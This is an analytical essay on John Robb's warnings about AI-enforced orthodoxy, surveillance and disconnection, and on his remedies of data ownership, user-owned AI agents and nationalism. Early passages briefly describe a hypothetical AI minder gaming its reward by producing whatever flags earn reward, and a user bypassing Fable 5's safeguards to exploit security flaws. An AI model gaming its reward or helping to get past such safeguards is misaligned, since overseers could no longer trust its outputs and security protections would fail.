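Robb writes that the Blue Network will bring X "into alignment" and that censors will align AIs, meaning that they will make companies and machines conform to an orthodoxy. AI researchers use "alignment" for the technical problem of making a system do what its designers or users intend. An AI that helps a user write a dissident pamphlet is aligned in the researchers' sense but not in Robb's, while an AI minder that reliably carries out a dictator's orders would be aligned in both.

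Technical alignment would therefore help whoever gives the instructions, including a censor. Alignment failures could hinder the censor. If trainers reward an AI minder for finding dissenters, it may learn to produce whatever flags earn rewards, regardless of what people are saying. That would do little to protect freedom, because the people it flagged would still suffer.

Developers' published rules give some idea of whether an orthodoxy is already in place. In October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised OpenAI's rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means that a model should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of what that is.

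On paper, this is close to the opposite of Robb's orthodox tutor, which would serve approved beliefs even against the wishes of the child and the parents. But OpenAI also decides what counts as harmful and sets boundaries that users cannot change. A government that wanted to impose an orthodoxy would try to move those boundaries. It could do this by having more opinions classified as harmful, without changing the language about faithfulness and agency.

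Rules are also only a statement of intent. A fairer test of a model's behaviour is to give it pairs of requests that differ only in their politics, such as essays for and against higher immigration, and compare how often it refuses and how well it argues. Repeated refusals on one side of an ordinary political dispute should count as evidence of orthodoxy, but a refusal to write malicious software should not. Subtle steering is harder to detect than refusal, because an AI tutor can answer every question and still always give one side the better arguments. A bias in one company's model would not amount to the long night while people could easily use another company's.

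### Who controls the models?

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off access to an AI model. Anthropic had released Fable 5, which had safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, which did not, to trusted partners. According to Robb in *Locking Down Autonomy*, officials concluded that both models could find and exploit security flaws very quickly, Fable after a user had bypassed its safeguards. They banned foreign nationals and anyone outside the United States from using either model. In response, Anthropic shut off both for everyone. By 30 June, about 100 vetted organisations had regained access to Mythos, while negotiations over Fable continued.

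Robb gives three reasons for the limits. Governments were putting national interests first again, AI executives had spent years talking up the danger, and AI had become much better at working alone. He thinks the executives wanted their warnings to make the government shut out competitors, especially those that release open-source models. In his view, security mattered less than keeping the benefits of AI in the hands of incumbent elites. He stresses the advantage of "superusers", skilled people who each direct three to five AIs at once and often claim to be at least ten times as productive. If the rest of the world loses access, it falls further behind with every new model.

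The Commerce Department ended the lockdown later on the day Robb described it, removing the limits on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic had added a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block attempts to exploit security flaws (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*).

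A restriction of about two weeks, followed by a specific security fix, looks more like an attempt to manage a cyber risk than a plan to reserve AI for an elite. The episode still matters for the long night because a government withdrew permission, a company switched off its product for all its customers, and the product came back with a new filter. The filter concerned hacking, but officials could use the same bargaining power to ask for a filter on opinions. American courts would be much more suspicious of such a request, though courts elsewhere might not be. Robb also expected Fable's users to have to show identification. An identity check may help to catch hackers, but it would also give a minder what it needs by attaching a name to every conversation.

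Robb's larger worry is who owns the AI. In *The Fall of the Republic* (May 2026), he imagined billions and eventually trillions of "AI slaves", most owned by a few wealthy people, and compared this with Rome after its second war against Carthage. Victory gave the Roman elite great wealth and an endless supply of slaves. They bought or seized the land of citizen farmers, worked it with slaves and violently resisted reform. Those farmers had served as Rome's soldiers and paid for their own equipment. Within about fifty years Rome could no longer raise armies from such farmers and turned to landless men, who became more loyal to their generals than to the republic, and civil wars followed.

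Robb relies on the ancient historians Appian and Plutarch, who wrote more than two centuries after the reforms failed, and he attributes a great deal to one cause. The comparison also has an obvious gap, because AI models, unlike slaves, can be copied. Anyone with the right hardware can copy and run a model whose developer has released it for download, so ownership of AI could spread in a way that ownership of slaves did not. Robb himself hopes that ordinary people will own AI agents.

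If ownership stays concentrated, though, the Roman story suggests that AI could weaken people's power by reducing the need for their work, a point that Robb's account of surveillance leaves out. Rome's citizens had power partly because the state needed them to farm and fight. Modern states and companies need people to work, so disconnecting someone also harms those who rely on that person's work. Cutting off the self-employed bookkeeper ruins her and leaves her clients without a bookkeeper, but the clients have much less reason to object once an AI can do their accounts.

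## What does he think could prevent it or end it?

Robb says much more about preventing the long night than about ending it. He expects the finished system to stop people from even discussing reform, so most of his remedies have to work before it is complete. The two he has developed furthest would make ordinary people harder to control by giving them property, first in their data and later in AI.

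### Owning your data

Robb took the first idea to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2021. In his written testimony, *Making Big Data Work for Us* (2021), he warned of "a long night of data-fueled oppression" and called for people to own their data. The Senate Banking Committee had already examined personal data ownership as a question of privacy and control in a hearing, *Data Ownership* (2019).

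Robb's plan starts with a legal right for people to own the records that companies collect about them, such as clicks and locations, and the writing and pictures they produce. Platforms could no longer claim any of it. The second step is a standard way to export the data. Facebook already offers an export, but a witness quoted in Tech Policy Press' *House Committee Explores Social Media Research and Data Transparency* complained that it leaves many things out. Robb told OODA Loop that people who know the systems could write a proper standard in six months.

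The data would then flow in real time to a data bank, which would pool it with other people's and license the pool to companies building AI. The bank would have a fiduciary duty to act in its customers' interests, as a financial adviser does. Customers would decide which uses to permit, and would receive royalties or services in return.

Robb compares people owning their data to peasants gaining land, with platforms as the feudal lords who farm their users for data. He thinks privacy law only softens this arrangement, like a rule that the lord may beat his peasants only on Sundays, whereas ownership would end it. The comparison is imperfect because a family can live off one field, while one person's browsing history is worth almost nothing until somebody combines it with millions of others.

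The sums involved are small. The Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing, *Big Data, Big Questions* (2024), gives Facebook's advertising revenue as $51.58 per American and Canadian user in one quarter, or about $206 a year. Robb conceded that users would not get all of it. Much of that revenue also pays for Facebook's software and its ability to hold people's attention. Raw data is far cheaper, and in 2013 the *Financial Times* calculated that basic facts such as age, gender and location sold for about 50 cents per thousand people.

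Robb's answer is for people to sell their data in bulk. In written replies to senators, *Questions for the Record* (2021), he imagined a data pool for all of North Carolina, with rival brokers competing to sign up residents. Slaiman (2021), in *Response to Questions for the Record*, supports the economics of this, pointing out that data gains value with scale and when it comes from different sources. But the same economics would favour the biggest broker, so the competition might not last.

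Pooling does less for people who don't want to sell. A contact list exposes friends, and a DNA test exposes relatives. *Too Much Data* (2022), by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, models a market in which one person's data reveals something about others. People who refuse to sell gain little privacy because other people's data already reveals much about them, so prices fall and everyone shares too much. Robb's closest answer is to pay for data "in aggregate", across a population. That would compensate people for what others reveal about them, but it would not restore their privacy.

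People may also sell their data for too little. In an experiment by Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker, published in 2017, MIT students were much more willing to hand over their friends' email addresses when offered free pizza. But according to early reports cited at the Senate hearing, more than 75% of Apple users refused tracking when shown a simple prompt. People seem to protect their data when doing so is easy, and a good data bank could make refusing as easy as Apple's prompt did.

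The bank itself is a bigger danger. Robb wants a verified digital identity, typically checked against government ID, to link each account to a living person. A data bank would therefore hold much of what an AI minder needs, already sorted by name. Fiduciary duty might keep the bank from betraying its customers for money, but a government could still get the data with a court order or a new law.

Data ownership would not prevent disconnection either, since a platform can ban somebody who owns all their data. Robb therefore asked for digital rights as well, including limits on bans, prompt notice of any penalty and a quick way to settle disputes. At the hearing, Slaiman proposed interoperability, which would require platforms to exchange messages with their rivals, as email providers do. This seems a more direct defence, because a hockey coach locked out of Facebook could still reach his team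 from another service.

The European Union has adopted more of Robb's plan than the United States has, although he told senators that European rules destroy data and would impoverish the continent. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to let users export their data continuously, and since 2023 the EU has also required companies that broker people's data to act in those people's best interests. No large data-bank industry has developed there, so a right to move data may not be enough to create one. On Trust Revolution, Robb described data ownership as a missed opportunity and compared internet users to sharecroppers on their own land.

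### Owning your AI

His newer proposal concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users. In *The AI Middle* (2026), Robb describes the man who repairs his pellet stove. The repairman has given an agent his annotated manuals and taught it to search for parts and read repair forums, so he can diagnose a fault and quote a price quickly. Robb expects such agents to become valuable property and to support a new middle class, as farms and then houses did. He thinks widely spread wealth would also be a "bulwark" against the long night.

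He proposes several rules to bring this about. Whoever builds an agent would own it, and the company supplying the underlying AI could not copy it or train on it. The agent would automatically become a company owned by its builder. Every such company would need a human who takes an active part, and the law would cap how many AIs one person could manage, to stop an investor from owning millions of them. Employees would get a share in the agents they help improve at work.

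Robb also wants people to run their agents under their own control. He told Trust Revolution that whatever they put into a centralised service will be "siphoned off to the cloud" and used to compete against them. The AI lockdown of June 2026 added another reason, because an agent built on a withdrawn model stops working no matter who owns it. Imagining the Digital Future's *AI Is the World's Largest Magic 8 Ball* (2026) describes AI that people own and operate themselves as inevitable, but as hard to imagine now as personal computing was in 1976.

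The self-employed bookkeeper could keep an agent on her own computer and go on preparing accounts after a ban, but local control would not fully protect her business. She would still need clients who could send her files and a bank that would accept their payments.

The cap would be hard to enforce too. One agent can start a hundred others, so officials would have to decide what counts as a single AI and keep a register of who runs each one. A government could also use that register to watch its most capable citizens.

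China fits poorly with the broader claim that property protects freedom. Around nine in ten Chinese households own their home, and the spread of ownership since the 1990s has not loosened the Communist Party's control. Robb could reply that the state sets the terms of this ownership because it still owns urban land. But the state would also set the terms on which Americans owned their AI agents if a national law incorporated every one of them.

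Robb thinks people have roughly ten years to pair with AI before an "economic singularity", a shift in who produces and receives wealth too fast for society to respond to. After that, he thinks, those who have not done so will be unable to catch up. His political forecast allows less time, because if the push for control resumes in 2029, a new middle class would have about three years to become rich and organised enough to resist it.

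He also advises individuals to walk away from anything that enrages them, even when the anger seems justified, because "You are being played." This is sensible advice for one person, and the experiment on X suggests that seeing fewer hostile posts makes people slightly warmer towards their opponents. But it could backfire as a defence against tyranny. Public anger at Edward Snowden's revelations helped push Congress to end the bulk collection of American phone records in 2015, and the programme might have continued if everyone had walked away.

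### Would encryption or Bitcoin be enough?

Trust Revolution asked Robb whether Bitcoin, encryption or decentralised networks could counter this kind of surveillance, and he said they probably couldn't. He thinks they can't match the control a full AI system would exert, and that the political demand for control is stronger than the technology.

A protest in Canada tested part of this in February 2022, when truckers opposed to COVID rules blockaded central Ottawa. The government invoked emergency powers, and banks froze more than 200 accounts without court orders. Supporters had also donated bitcoin. Police told exchanges not to deal with the wallets involved, but organisers still passed much of the money to truckers. Bitcoin got donations past the banks, but it was much less useful for buying diesel or paying rent, and its public ledger helped investigators follow the money.

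The case for encryption is stronger, because encryption makes mass surveillance more expensive. A government can read a day of American conversation for a few million dollars only if it already has the recordings. If strong encryption forced it to break into phones one at a time, at an assumed $1,000 each, reaching 340 million people would cost $340 billion. The government could still afford to spy on a few thousand suspects, but the long night depends on watching everyone, so encryption could prevent it without protecting every dissident.

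A government could get around encryption by ordering companies to scan messages on the phone before they are encrypted. Robb is right that the outcome would then depend on politics, but politics doesn't always favour control. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order services to scan private messages for child abuse material. Because of encryption, the authorities had to ask for this power openly, so opponents could fight it. After three years of opposition, member governments dropped compulsory scanning from their version of the law.

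### A restored nation or a new frontier

Robb blames the loss of national loyalty for the chaos that leads to the long night, so the obvious collective remedy is to restore that loyalty. But a revived nationalism could also become the orthodoxy that networks and AI enforce.

Robb defines nationalism as putting the nation's culture, interests and sovereignty before all other identities. His definition sets no limit on what the nation may demand, and he accepts that some extreme forms of nationalism make outsiders seem less than human. China, the country he does not consider hollow, is also his closest model of the long night. National cohesion may therefore prevent tyranny by a frightened, hollow state but make tyranny easier for a confident one.

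America had its own version in the late 1940s and 1950s, when national loyalty was strong and Hollywood studios refused to employ writers and actors they suspected of communism. Many had committed no crime. They lost their work and many of their friends, which is close to what Robb means by disconnection. The blacklist weakened partly because banned writers could sell scripts under false names, which an AI minder would be meant to prevent.

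The nationalism Robb proposes as a remedy needs some limit, and building it around the Constitution and the right to dissent would make it safer. It also conflicts with his hopes for AI. He lists the return of national priorities among the causes of the June 2026 lockdown, so a state that revives nationalism as he wants can also take away the AI tools he wants individuals to have.

Robb is more optimistic about space. In *The Space Breakout* (November 2025), he argues that a new frontier offers an escape from the inward-looking, globalised decisions driving the world towards collapse. He credits SpaceX with making this possible, expects launch costs to fall below $100 a kilogram, and thinks the AI investment bubble could pay for the expansion. A frontier might help by giving ambitious people somewhere to try ideas the establishment at home rejects.

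But a settler in space depends on machines far more than a farmer on the American frontier did, and disconnection would be fatal. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has argued that space settlements could be unusually prone to tyranny, because whoever controls the oxygen controls everyone. And very few people are likely to live in space by 2029.

### Would it collapse by itself?

Even if prevention fails, Robb expects the order to end. He wrote in December 2025 that its orthodoxy leads to "inevitable failure and eventual collapse" because it conflicts with reality and human nature. He did not say there when or how the collapse would happen.

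Regimes can survive when their orthodoxies collide with reality. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported imaginary harvests to please their superiors, the state took grain that villages needed, and tens of millions of people died. The Communist Party is still in power. North Korea's government also survived a catastrophic famine in the 1990s. A regime can abandon a failed policy and keep its power, as China's did in December 2022, when it dropped its zero-COVID rules after protests, having insisted on them for years.

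The political scientist Milan Svolik found that of 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, coups removed about two-thirds and popular uprisings about a tenth. Removing a leader doesn't always end the system. Barbara Geddes found in 1999 that single-party regimes, which can replace their leaders more easily, had lasted about 23 years on average, compared with about nine for military regimes.

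Dictatorships have also been lasting longer. Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright calculated in 2020 that the typical one ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and for nearly 25 years since 2000. They found that the regimes that used digital repression most were among the most durable. Stable governments may have more money for such tools, so this doesn't prove that the tools kept them in power longer.

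AI could prolong a regime by giving it better information. Dictators struggle to learn the truth because frightened people hide it. The economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite images of night-time lights, and estimated that autocracies exaggerate their yearly growth by about 35%. A ruler could use similar data to catch lying officials and see a famine coming. AI could also detect private discontent. The economist Timur Kuran argued that the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone because people had hidden their discontent until they saw that others shared it.

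But Robb's system trains its AIs to follow the orthodoxy, and an AI that can't report that a policy has failed is a poor adviser. The rulers could keep a model without this training for themselves, much as Soviet officials received news bulletins that were withheld from the public. They would then know that the orthodoxy was false, but they would still have to decide whether to change it. China had detailed data on infections and people's movements throughout the pandemic, yet it kept its zero-COVID policy for months after the Omicron variant had made it very hard to sustain.

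Automation would also change the risk of a coup. East German security forces did not fire on a crowd of about 70,000 in Leipzig in October 1989, but an automated system might fire in the same situation. It could also watch generals and ministers as closely as everyone else. But Robb expects a very small group to run the long night, and a small group is easier to overthrow from inside. A plotter might only need control of a few accounts, without the support of an army.

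Stagnation seems most likely to bring the order down through competition from abroad. Soviet leaders could see that Western countries were richer, and that comparison helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev to attempt the reforms that ended the system. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a totalitarian world government would last far longer than past regimes, partly because it would have no freer rivals. If Robb's order took hold in only some countries, their citizens and rulers could watch the others pull ahead, but they would have no such comparison if it took hold everywhere.
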